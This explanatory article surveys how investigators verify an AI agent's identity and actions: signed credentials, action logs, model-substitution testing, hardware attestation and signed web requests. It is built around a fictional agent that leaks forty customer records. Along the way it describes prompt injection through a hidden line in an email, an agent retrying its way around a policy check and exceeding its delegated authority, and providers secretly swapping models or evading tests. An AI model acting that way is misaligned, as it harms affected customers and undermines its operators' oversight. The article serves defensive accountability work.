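# Verifying what an AI agent is and what it did: signed credentials, action logs and published documentation

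## The two questions, the people who ask them and the tools they have

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. While a chatbot returns text to the person who asked for it, an agent can also send that text to someone else, pay an invoice, change a file or run a program, often without a person approving each step. When something goes wrong, the people affected may know little about the agent and may never have chosen to deal with it. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes an investigator's need to determine, after an agent causes harm, which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting.

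An investigator can draw on signed credentials, logs of the agent's actions and its makers' published documentation. Websites have long used certificates and computers have long kept logs, but people have only recently begun using such tools for agents. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report stated that it was too early to assess whether identity frameworks for agents would be effective or practical at scale. By July 2026, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud already offered agent identity services as products, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

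### One email

Suppose an insurance firm uses an agent for routine correspondence. An employee asks it to send the details of one claim to an outside loss adjuster, a specialist who assesses damage. The agent searches the customer database, puts the results in an attachment and emails it from the firm's account. The next morning the adjuster replies that the attachment contains the records of forty customers.

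The case is fictional but close to one that *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses to ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Before anyone can settle compliance or responsibility, they need to answer two factual questions. The first is what the agent is, including which model it uses, what software the model runs inside, who set it up and whom it acts for. The second is what the agent did, including which records it read, what it sent and to whom, and whether anyone approved the sending.

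The answers depend on each other. If the agent logged in with the employee's password, the mail server's log shows an email from the employee, so the firm can have an accurate record of the email and still not know whether a person or a program sent it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes this as a loss of attribution, because an action that an agent takes with a person's credential looks like that person's own in every later log. The practice seems to be common. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys and the rest on people's credentials.

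Knowing which agent acted does not show what it did either. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential establishing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

### Who is involved, and what each needs to know

The model in the example only produces text, some of which requests a tool. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out those requests, so the model never contacts the mail server directly. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened during the run. The software that sent the forty records therefore also wrote the main account of how it came to send them.

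A developer is an organisation that builds the model or the agent product. In this example, one company trained the model, and another built the email agent around it and sold it to the insurer. The insurer is the operator because it runs the agent. It is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and it gave its instruction through an employee. A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to deal with an agent. The adjuster became one on receiving the email. Affected parties are all those affected by the agent's actions, whether or not they chose to deal with it. Here they include the forty customers and the adjuster.

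A company that trains a model, builds an agent on it and uses the agent in its own offices is developer, operator and principal at once, and would be investigating itself after an incident. When different organisations hold these roles, the evidence is scattered among them. Casper and colleagues expect model developers to supply verifiable information about a model's origin and capabilities, agent developers to build the systems that issue credentials and record actions, and operators to configure those systems for the work at hand. They also say cloud platforms should tie credentials to a particular computing environment so that stolen ones cannot be used elsewhere. An agent has no legal personality, so the party it acted for is ultimately one of these organisations or a person.

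One of the forty customers wants to know whether her record was sent out, what was in it and who has it now. The model's version number doesn't help her. She may not know that the insurer uses an agent, and she has no access to its records, so she depends on what the insurer chooses or is obliged to tell her.

Before anyone knew of a fault, the adjuster had to decide whether the message really came from the insurer and, if a program sent it, whether the insurer had authorised that program to do so. Answering those questions does not require the agent's full history. After the disclosure, the adjuster's position changes because the adjuster now holds a copy of the email that neither the insurer nor the harness can alter.

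The insurer needs far more detail, including the order of events. Nian and colleagues describe a variant of their scene in which a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent tries again with different content, and a person approves the second attempt. If the record holds only the database query and the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent got around the check. Responsibility may also run through several layers, from the user to the agent, then to an add-on "skill", a tool and an outside service. A record of the last layer shows what executed the action but not what set it off.

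The company that trained the model most needs to know whether the model was at fault, because agents at other firms might then make the same mistake. It would want the exact model version, the full text the model received and the model's reply. It does not need the customers' names, which the insurer has good reason to withhold. The company that built the email agent has the narrower question of whether its product should have let forty records be sent in reply to a request about one claim.

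### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Much of this evidence is handled by people who might gain by changing it. Cryptography can be used to detect changes and to link a statement to whoever made it. The basic definitions come from the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), published by NIST, the US standards agency.

A hash function turns data into a string of fixed length, called the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. It is computationally infeasible to find a file that produces a given hash, or two different files that share one, so a hash can serve as a file's fingerprint. Suppose the insurer's mail gateway, the server its outgoing mail passes through, stores the hash of each attachment it delivers. An investigator can later hash the adjuster's copy, and if the two hashes match, the adjuster has the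 file that the gateway delivered. The gateway does not have to keep forty people's data for this comparison. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a mail gateway this task in a constructed case about an agent that emails documents.

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash does not identify who computed it. Someone who can replace both a file and its stored hash could hide a change to the file.

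A key pair links a message to its signer. It consists of two mathematically related keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner may give to anyone. To sign a message, the owner's software usually hashes it, uses the private key to compute a digital signature from the hash, and sends the signature with the message. Anyone with the public key can then hash the message they received and check whether the signature fits that hash. The check fails if the message has changed since it was signed or if the signature was made without the matching private key.

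If the insurer signs every message its agent sends, and the adjuster's mail program finds the signature valid, the adjuster knows that the holder of the insurer's private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature doesn't show that the message is true. The email with forty records would pass the test as readily as a correct one, and so would an email that falsely claimed a manager's approval. A valid signature also doesn't show that a person read the message, because a harness with access to the key can sign whatever the model produces. The holder could even be someone who stole the key, so NIST says the security of the whole system depends on the owner keeping it secret.

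A valid signature doesn't show who owns the key. NIST gives the example of someone who signs a message with his own key pair and claims that the signature is the US president's. The signature would pass the mathematical test, because the test involves the key and not the name. A certificate addresses this by adding another signature. A certification authority, which the recipient already trusts, establishes the owner's identity and signs a statement that the public key belongs to that owner. The authority should also make the applicant prove that he has the private key. Otherwise, a dishonest applicant could register someone else's public key under his own name and claim to have written that person's messages. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how carefully the authority checked.

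### Credentials, logs and documentation

A credential applies the same idea to facts other than who owns a key. It is a signed statement about an agent that others can check with the issuer's public key. W3C, the standards body for the web, has a general format for digital credentials. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) explains the roles in this format with the example of a university degree, where the university issues the credential, the graduate holds it and an employer's system checks it. The insurer could issue a credential stating that the agent acts for it and may email outside adjusters about open claims until the end of the year. Such a statement includes a delegation, which is a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that delegated credentials carry separate identifiers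 for the principal and the agent, which would prevent the confusion between the employee and the program in the mail server's log.

Signatures already have a simpler use in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which, Casper and colleagues report, signs its outgoing web requests so that websites can tell them from an impostor's. A signature or credential can identify anything from a trained model to a single running copy of an agent, and for some purposes the recipient does not need to know which. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a wire transfer, where an outsider can check the signature to see that someone authorised the payment without deciding whether "the same" agent has persisted over time.

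An action log is a time-ordered record of what an agent did, such as its tool calls, messages and approvals. A log is less useful when its entries lack detail. Nian and colleagues give the example of an entry that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. From that entry, the insurer can tell that the agent looked something up but not whose records it read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls for identifiers that distinguish individual copies of an agent, since a firm may run many identical ones at once. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* objects to conventional logging because the party whose behaviour is at issue writes, stores and displays the record. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran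 the agent. Hash chains, which tie each entry to the one before it, can expose later edits, but they cannot restore an entry that the harness never wrote.

Agent documentation consists of public descriptions, such as the model cards and system cards in which developers report how they built and tested a model or a larger system. Agent cards describe an agent in a form that other software can read, and public indexes collect entries on many agents. The insurer might consult any of these before buying, but they describe the product and don't record particular events such as the email to the adjuster. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction: an agent's configuration can show what the agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. A document also may not match the product in use. Otsuka and colleagues class a model card as a disclosure rather than a verifiable credential,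 because it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model a firm has deployed is the one on the card.

### Verification and trust

Verifying a statement means checking it against evidence, while trusting it means accepting it without that check. The distinction is easy to lose because technical standards use "verify" in a narrower sense. W3C defines verifying a credential as establishing that it is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, and explicitly excludes evaluating whether the claims inside are true. The recipient still has to decide which issuers to believe, and about what. An adjuster whose software verifies the agent's credential has confirmed that the insurer vouches for the agent, but not that the insurer had good grounds for doing so.

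Checking against evidence also requires some trust. The adjuster relies on the certification authority to have identified the right company and on the insurer to have guarded its key. The insurer can compare the agent's log with the gateway's list of delivered emails. A match verifies the log on that point, provided the gateway's list is accurate. Assuming so takes little trust if a separate team runs the gateway and the agent cannot alter its records, but much more if the same harness writes both the log and the list.

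The customer can check less. Suppose the insurer writes to tell her that her record was not in the attachment. The insurer may have verified this thoroughly, with matching hashes and the adjuster's own copy of the file, but she has seen none of that evidence. If the letter carries a valid digital signature, she can verify that it came from the insurer, but she still has to take the insurer's word about what the attachment contained.

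## What an agent is, and how far that can be tested

If an investigator asks which agent sent the forty records, the insurer's employee might name a product, the company that trained the model might give a version number, and a systems administrator might point to one process on one server. All three could be right. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "this agent" and warn that people who confuse them choose the wrong tools.

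### Four meanings of "this agent"

The phrase "AI agent" can mean the trained model. A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and an architecture that determines how those numbers process an input. It stays the same until someone retrains it. Two firms that run the same weights run the same model in this sense, even if one uses it for insurance claims and the other for writing software. A hash of the weights can identify the model exactly.

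The phrase can also mean the configured agent, which is a model together with its instructions, tools and memory. The model receives its standing instructions, called the system prompt, before any user's request. In this sense, the insurer's email agent is a model with a prompt about claims correspondence, access to the customer database and the mail server, and any notes it keeps between tasks. All of these can change. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses in the configured agent, since an attacker can insert instructions, steal a credential or misuse a tool without changing the model.

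A running instance, which Otsuka and colleagues call a workload, is one execution of the agent on a particular machine. The insurer might run one instance on a quiet day and fifty after a storm. Cloud software can already give each instance its own short-lived certificate after checking details such as the program image it started from.

Delegated authority is a permission, separate from the software itself, that can be granted to a model, a configured agent or a running instance. For example, if an insurer permits an agent to email outside adjusters about open claims, that permission could remain in force after the insurer moves the agent to a new server.

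*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject differently, into a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its behaviour over time, a cryptographic identity and a delegation. It treats a mismatch between the behaviour and the claimed model as a sign that someone has swapped the model. Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as an identity signal because a model's responses vary. Their objection holds for a single response but is too strong when there are many. A model's responses follow a probability distribution, and the tests described below can often recognise a model from a few dozen or a few hundred of them.

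### Copies, changes and sub-agents

The definitions help identify the facts an investigator needs, though they do not assign responsibility by themselves. Suppose the insurer runs a thousand copies of its email agent with the same model and configuration. If the copies also share a grant of authority, only the running instance distinguishes them. An investigator has to identify the instance to find the run that attached the forty records. The insurer is responsible for that run whichever copy it was, because all the copies acted under its authority. A fault in the model's weights would be present in every copy.

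Copying causes a different problem when agents vote or rate one another. Otsuka and colleagues describe hundreds of instances presenting the same credential at once, so that one party appears to be many. The relevant count is then the number of principals behind the instances.

Suppose the insurer's technical staff rewrite the system prompt on Monday and the agent sends the forty records on Tuesday. The model and the delegated authority stay the same, but the configured agent is no longer the one the insurer tested. The investigator needs the exact prompt in use on Tuesday and the name of whoever approved it.

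Some configuration changes should arguably end the agent's authority as well. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes an agent that is certified to write and test code and then acquires a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Its credentials remain valid under the existing frameworks that Zhou reviews. Zhou's own certificate names the model and includes a hash of the complete list of tools, with their versions and permissions. Adding a tool makes the hashes differ, and the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises it again. The hash does not cover the agent's memories or its users' preferences, and a new system prompt would not change it either. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could change the code without affecting the certificate.

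In a silent model swap, the model changes while the configuration, the running harness and the grant can all stay the same. Suppose the provider hosting the insurer's model replaces it with a cheaper one without telling anyone. If the cheaper model then causes the disclosure, an investigator who relies on the contract will blame the company that trained the advertised model, although that model never handled the request. In this case, the investigator most needs to know which model ran and who made the swap.

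An agent can also change course because of text it has read. An incoming email might contain a hidden line telling the agent to attach every record it can find, a technique called prompt injection. The weights, the insurer's settings, the running instance and the grant all stay the same. Otsuka and colleagues point out that every cryptographic check still passes while the agent follows an attacker's instructions. The delegated authority matters most here, because the insurer permitted an email about one claim and the agent sent forty records, which shows that it exceeded its authority. To find out why, the investigator needs the text that this particular instance read.

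The email agent might start a second agent to search the database. This sub-agent is a new running instance and usually a new configured agent, with its own instructions and perhaps another model. Only the email agent's authority should carry over, and only in part, since a sub-agent that searches one table doesn't need to send email. The insurer remains the principal, but this is difficult to prove when the chain of agents is longer. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can show which person authorised an action three or four steps down the chain. They also cite a 2026 survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents.

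### Comparing an API's answers with a reference

Most firms do not run the models their agents use. The agents reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns text, and the provider may have reasons to use a different model from the one it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list lower costs as the obvious motive but also mention harmless ones, such as moving requests away from an overloaded machine.

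Some services supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, in which about 45.8% of the services failed a check of the model's identity. One service advertised GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. These figures concern unofficial resellers and are weak evidence about the large cloud providers.

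Asking a model for its name does not reliably identify it. Cai and colleagues asked several open models identity questions 500 times each. The answers gave at most the model family and developer. When asked directly about their size or numerical precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama usually changed the name they gave, too.

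A better test compares many answers from the suspect API with many answers from a reference, which can be the developer's official API or a copy of the model on the tester's own machine. In the method called model equality testing, the tester sends the same prompts to both and measures how similar the answers are. Similarity here means the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, a token being a word or part of a word. The tester computes

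average similarity within the API's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time. If few shuffles produce a result as large as the original, the tester concludes that the API is serving something else.

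This kind of test often misses subtle changes such as quantisation, in which a provider stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Cai and colleagues applied model equality testing to quantised versions of smaller models and detected the change in fewer than 20% of trials. They also trained classifiers to distinguish the quantised models' text from the originals', but these did no better than chance. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

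Researchers disagree about whether quantisation should count as a substitution. Cai and colleagues count undisclosed quantisation as one. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes several quantised versions among the legitimate ways of serving a model. The choice affects how to interpret a test that detects a difference. Zhang and colleagues' test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level software. A tester therefore has to decide which differences the customer has accepted before calling any of them fraud.

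Every such test also depends on a trustworthy reference. For an open model, the tester can download the weights. For a closed one, the only reference is usually the developer's own API, so the test can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that swaps the model everywhere at once. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, where models tend to differ. It reports that, with an official API as the reference, this method caught all 155 substitutions tried across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 control comparisons.

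The provider may also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends familiar benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Ordinary-looking prompts are harder to recognise as tests. Some APIs also return the probability the model gave each token, and Cai and colleagues consider tests based on those probabilities stronger. But in March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed did not supply them.

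One agent task can take many exchanges, so a dishonest provider can also swap models partway through. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines such swaps, in which the substitute continues from text that the advertised model wrote. A test that gave the official model the same conversation history detected the swap at a rate of 0.81 for closed models and 0.9 to 1.0 for models run locally. The test needs repeated calls to the official model, which adds to the cost. The paper also warns that a reseller could use its findings to hide a swap by making it later and keeping the advertised model's text in the history.

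### One request in ten

Suppose the insurer's provider answers one request in ten, chosen at random, with a cheaper model, and the insurer hires a tester. Each answer has a 90% chance of being genuine, so the chance that *m* answers are all genuine is 0.9^*m*. That chance is 35% after 10 requests and falls below 5% after 29, so the tester needs 29 requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one answer from the cheaper model.

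Receiving the answer does not mean recognising it. Zhang and colleagues call an answer a "tell" if it would be unusual for the advertised model. Let *ε* be the substituted share of requests, *q* the share of the cheaper model's answers that are tells, and *δ* the risk of missing the substitution that the tester will accept. If a single tell is enough to raise the alarm, the required number of requests is at most

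*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*ε* × *q*).

With *ε* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.05, this gives 3.0 / 0.05, or 60 requests.

The tester must also avoid accusing an honest provider, because the genuine model sometimes gives unusual answers too. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, false tells must be rarer than 0.05/60, or one in 1,200 answers, to keep the risk of a false accusation below 5% over 60 requests. If one genuine answer in a hundred looks like a tell, an honest provider would fail this test 45% of the time. The tester can reduce this risk by requiring several tells before raising an alarm. With 130 requests and a threshold of four tells, an honest provider triggers the alarm in about 4% of tests and the dishonest one in about 95%. Detecting the substitution while keeping false accusations rare takes 130 requests rather than 29.

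These numbers assume that half of the cheaper model's answers stand out. If the two models write so similarly that no single answer reliably shows which one wrote it, the tester has to look for a slight shift in the average. The number of requests needed then grows with the inverse square of the substituted share, so if a provider substitutes one request in twenty instead of one in ten, the test needs four times as many requests rather than twice as many.

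Zhang and colleagues measured how hard it is to detect substitution in real models by asking them for random numbers and strings, which different models produce with different biases. For clearly different commercial models, about 32 requests were enough to reliably rank a stream with 10% substitution as more suspicious than an honest one. Keeping false alarms below a fixed limit would take more requests. Their working audit used 80 requests and detected 30% substitution with an average probability of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. Those results exclude 54 of 272 pairs of models that were too hard to distinguish.

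Mei and colleagues, who work at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested the one-in-ten case more directly. Their method needs the advertised model's weights. The tester sends ordinary prompts and feeds each answer through a local copy of the model to see how surprising it is, where a token counts as more surprising the lower the probability that the model gave it. The score for an answer is

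*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest providers choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. These settings shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method finds the single temperature that best centres the batch's scores. It then counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3 and compares the count with a limit derived from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, it raises an alarm if more than 7 answers in 200 exceed that threshold.

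The researchers mixed real answers from substitute models with genuine answers they generated themselves. The table shows the share of mixtures the method detected when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and one answer in ten came from the substitute.

| Substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
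| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

On 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. A test of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so expense is hardly an obstacle. The zeros in the last row are a more serious problem. Even when a quarter of the long answers came from that version of the older model, the method detected the substitution in only 7% of trials. A clean result therefore rules out some substitutes far better than others.

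The method can also flag a service that hasn't changed the model. One service in the study openly added its own system prompt to customers' requests, and the method flagged it in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. A flag therefore doesn't show whether the provider changed the model or only its configuration.

### Checking the model before issuing a credential

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the organisation issuing an agent's credential test the model first. The issuer sends the agent a fresh prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the claimed model puts into its text. The model's developer keeps the embedding method secret but publishes what others need to detect the watermark. If the issuer finds the watermark, it accepts the claim about the model and then checks the agent's tools and abilities.

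Xu and colleagues prove that their scheme is secure if the watermark is secure and the issuer is honest. Their experiments measure the cost and speed of the identity system, but not how often the watermark check catches a false claim. The proof does not remove some weaknesses in the check. Cai and colleagues note that several models may share one watermark. An agent could also forward the issuer's prompt to the claimed model and return the reply, which would show that the agent has access to that model but not that it normally uses it. The issuer tests the model before signing, so the operator can change the model afterwards.

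### Hardware attestation

A statistical test of a provider cannot show which model answered the request that led to the forty records. Even if the cheaper model handled 10% of the traffic that week, it may have had no part in that email. Attestation, a signed report of what software is running on a machine, can come closer to identifying the model that answered.

Remote attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. When the provider loads a program there, the hardware computes a hash of it. The tester sends a fresh random number, and the hardware returns a report containing the hash and the number, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The tester checks the signature and compares the hash with the value expected for the advertised software. To cover the model as well,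 the program can hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the report. The tester must also check that the answers come from the environment that produced the report, for instance by connecting to it with a key identified in the report.

A hash of the weights recorded in an ordinary document is much weaker. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier identity scheme because its hash specifies which model the agent should use, but nothing checks this while the agent runs.

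The tester now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word, since anyone who extracts a signing key could produce valid reports for software that is not running. Someone must also say which hash belongs to which model. A developer can publish the hash without releasing the weights, but outsiders then have to take its word that the hash belongs to the model it has described and tested.

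Cai and colleagues judge the performance overhead to be lower than that of cryptographic proofs, but the provider must own suitable hardware and agree to use it. Compatibility between manufacturers is improving. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system in which protected environments on Intel and AMD processors can verify each other.

Attestation covers only what the report includes. The insurer could attest its harness while the harness sends every request to an unattested model elsewhere. Zhou notes that an attested agent can still acquire new tools unless the report or the credential covers them. Attestation does not prevent copying, because an operator can run the same software in protected environments on many machines. It also does not protect against prompt injection, because the hardware will run an unmodified program even when its input is an attacker's text.

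### Proofs of inference and replay

A provider can in principle prove mathematically that it ran the right model. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, a value similar to a hash that fixes them without revealing them. For each request, it computes the answer and a proof that this answer follows from the input and the committed weights. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, which is why such methods are called zero-knowledge proofs. The customer does not have to trust the provider or a chip manufacturer, but does have to trust the proof system and know that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.

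The obstacle is producing the proof, which Cai and colleagues say involves substantial overhead for large language models. Checking can be quick. Zhou reports 13.8 milliseconds for a version of the credential scheme that uses zero-knowledge techniques, compared with 97 microseconds for the basic version. Those times do not include generating a proof for every step of a large model's computation.

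Methods that need less computation provide less certainty or require the provider's cooperation. Otsuka and colleagues describe SVIP, which uses the model's internal states as it writes an answer to produce a signal linking the answer to that model. Mei and colleagues cite two methods from 2025, TOPLOC and DiFR, that verify inference with the provider's help. Both have to allow for small numerical differences because the same weights can produce slightly different results on different machines.

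A verifier can also repeat the work. Under Zhou's proposal, the agent records its inputs and settings, and a verifier with access to the same model runs some of the requests again and looks for answers that differ by more than a declared tolerance. If a fraction *ε* of all answers would fail this comparison, the chance of passing *n* randomly chosen checks is (1 − *ε*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance equal to an accepted risk *α* gives Zhou's bound:

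*ε* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

With *α* = 0.05, the bound falls just below 10% after 29 passed checks, which is also the number of requests in the simplest version of the one-in-ten example. After 100 passed checks, it falls to about 3%. An investigator can also replay the particular request behind the forty records, and a survey of other traffic is no substitute for doing so.

Replay is less reliable when a model's answers vary between runs. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold variation in how consistently they reproduced their answers. If a model's answers vary widely, the check must allow for large differences, and a cheaper substitute may pass. Verification becomes harder when agents pass work to each other. Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks end-to-end verification for every agent after it, because those agents may have correctly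 processed a wrong input.

### What a known system will do next

Even if the insurer knows the exact weights, prompt, tools and program, it does not know what the agent will write tomorrow. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the harness or provider usually draws one at random using those probabilities. An early difference of one token can change the rest of the text, including the name of a file or the terms of a database search.

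The operator can reduce this variation by having the model always choose the most likely token. The agent would then respond almost identically to identical inputs, but tomorrow's email will be a different input, and in general nobody can work out the response from the weights without running the model. The email could also contain an attack, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that any cryptographic method could prove an agent's reasoning is free of such interference.

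Testing the configured agent gives some idea of the risk. Suppose it attaches the wrong records to one in every thousand emails on average. A trial of 1,000 emails would have a 37% chance of showing no errors. Over the next 10,000 emails, the insurer should expect about ten, even though the agent's model and configuration had passed every check.

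## Signed credentials: who vouches for an agent and what the signature covers

The adjuster can't use any of these tests on the insurer's agent. An outsider usually sees a single message and has to decide quickly whether to accept it, without access to the model or the machine it runs on. A signed credential lets the outsider rely on someone who knows more about the agent. Its value depends on who signed it and what the signature covers.

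### A signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that agents can use to identify themselves to websites. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the September 2026 version. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

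Suppose the adjuster runs a website where insurers can look up a claim's status. The company that built the insurer's email agent also hosts it, along with agents for many other insurers. The agent has to read the page about a customer's claim to answer her question.

The hosting company has already created a key pair and published the public key in a file called a key directory, at a fixed path on its web domain. The directory can list several keys, each with a start and end date. The company and the adjuster's site don't need to have been in contact before.

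To sign the request, the harness assembles a short text from chosen parts of it, which must include the name of the site and the address of the key directory. The harness adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a tag that marks the signature's purpose and a hash of the public key that identifies the key. It signs the text with the private key and sends the signature in the request's headers, the lines of technical information sent with every web request.

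When the request arrives, the site checks whether it has stored a recent copy of that directory. If not, it downloads the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file comes from the hosting company's domain. The site picks the key with the matching identifier, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the expiry time. If the site cannot reach the directory and has no copy, the result is "unverified". Meunier and Major tell sites to keep this result separate from "invalid", because a failed download is not evidence about the sender.

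The site must store each key together with the directory it came from. If it stored keys under their identifiers alone, an attacker could publish a key in his own directory and send a harmless request signed with it, so that the site stores the key. He could then sign another request with the same key but name the hosting company's directory. The site would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the company. The company could not stop this by changing its keys, because the site would never check the company's directory.

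A valid result shows that someone who holds a key from the named directory signed the covered parts of the request. If the adjuster knows that the domain belongs to the hosting company, it can conclude that the company's service sent the request and apply its rules for that company, such as a limit on requests per minute. But the adjuster still doesn't know which insurer is the customer, which employee gave the instruction, whether the agent may see this claim or what the agent will do with the information. Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of the protocol. They also discourage companies from tying a key to an individual, because websites could use the key to track that person.

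The signature protects only the parts of the request that it covers. Under the draft's minimum requirements, someone who copies a signature from a badly secured server could attach it to a different request to the same site, even one that deletes the claim. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and an agent can reduce the risk further by signing more of the request.

| Parts the agent signs | What someone with a copy of the signature could send to the site before it expires |
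|---|---|
| The site's name | Any request |
| The site's name, the type of request and the page | The same type of request for the same page, with other search terms or content |
| The type of request and the full address, including search terms | The same request with other content |
| All of these and a hash of the content | Only the same request again |
| All of these and a one-time number that the site checks | Nothing, once the site has received the original |

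Meunier and Major do not require the hash of the content, because most automated requests only read pages and have no content to protect. An agent that submits forms or orders goods has good reason to include the hash.

### How many sites notice a false name

Many sites still recognise agents by the user-agent string, a header in which the visiting program gives its own name. Anyone can copy it. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports a test in which the company sent requests to 698,214 sites under the name of ChatGPT's web agent. Of these sites, 79.7% let the request through and 17.8% stopped it. OpenAI publishes the agent's network addresses, so the sites could have detected the impersonation by checking where the requests came from.

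DataDome sells bot-detection software, so it has an interest in showing that most sites need it. Its test also does not show that 80% of sites would give an impostor special access. A site that lets everyone read its public pages has no reason to stop a visitor, whatever name the visitor uses. The result is not evidence of a weakness in Web Bot Auth either, because DataDome copied a name and did not forge a signature.

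Impersonation occurs. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility* reports that DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's. Together, these equal about 0.3% of the 7.9 billion AI agent requests that DataDome counted in January and February 2026, a total given in Mitchell (2026), *Spoofed AI agents flood websites, straining defences*. The counts exclude any impostors that DataDome's software missed.

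According to DataDome, 80% of AI agents have no signature or other reliable identification. A site that blocked every unverified agent would therefore turn away many legitimate ones along with the impostors.

### Identifying a running program

The adjuster's site only has to identify the hosting company, but the systems behind the agent need to identify which program is calling them. A customer database that receives a query should be able to distinguish the email agent from a payroll program on the same machine. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies identify agents the same way they identify their other workloads, or running programs. The paper calls the complete arrangement an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS.

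AIMS builds on SPIFFE, an open standard that many companies already use. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, such as the insurer's own systems, and a path that identifies the workload, such as the claims email agent. Otsuka and colleagues explain how SPIRE, the standard's reference software, issues a matching credential. When a process requests a credential, SPIRE, which runs on every machine, checks details such as the system account the process runs under, the hash of its program image and details of the cloud machine. The process receives a short-lived credential only if these match what an administrator has registered, so the payroll program cannot get the email agent's credential simply by requesting it.

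The agent and the database can then each present a certificate when they open a connection. A proxy between them makes this harder, because the agent's connection ends at the proxy and the database receives only the proxy's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe signatures on individual messages. Each signature includes the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, and proves that the sender holds the private key belonging to its credential. WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity, is developing the formats.

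The AIMS draft forbids giving the language model access to credentials. The harness keeps them and uses them when the model requests an action. An email with hidden instructions therefore cannot make the model reveal a key, because the key never appears in the text the model reads. The email could still make the model request a harmful action.

A workload credential is only as specific as the facts that SPIRE checks. If the administrator registered a program image and the agent loads its system prompt from elsewhere after starting, changing the prompt does not change the credential. The draft allows companies to check more before issuing a credential, including the agent's configuration and hardware attestation, but does not require any particular check.

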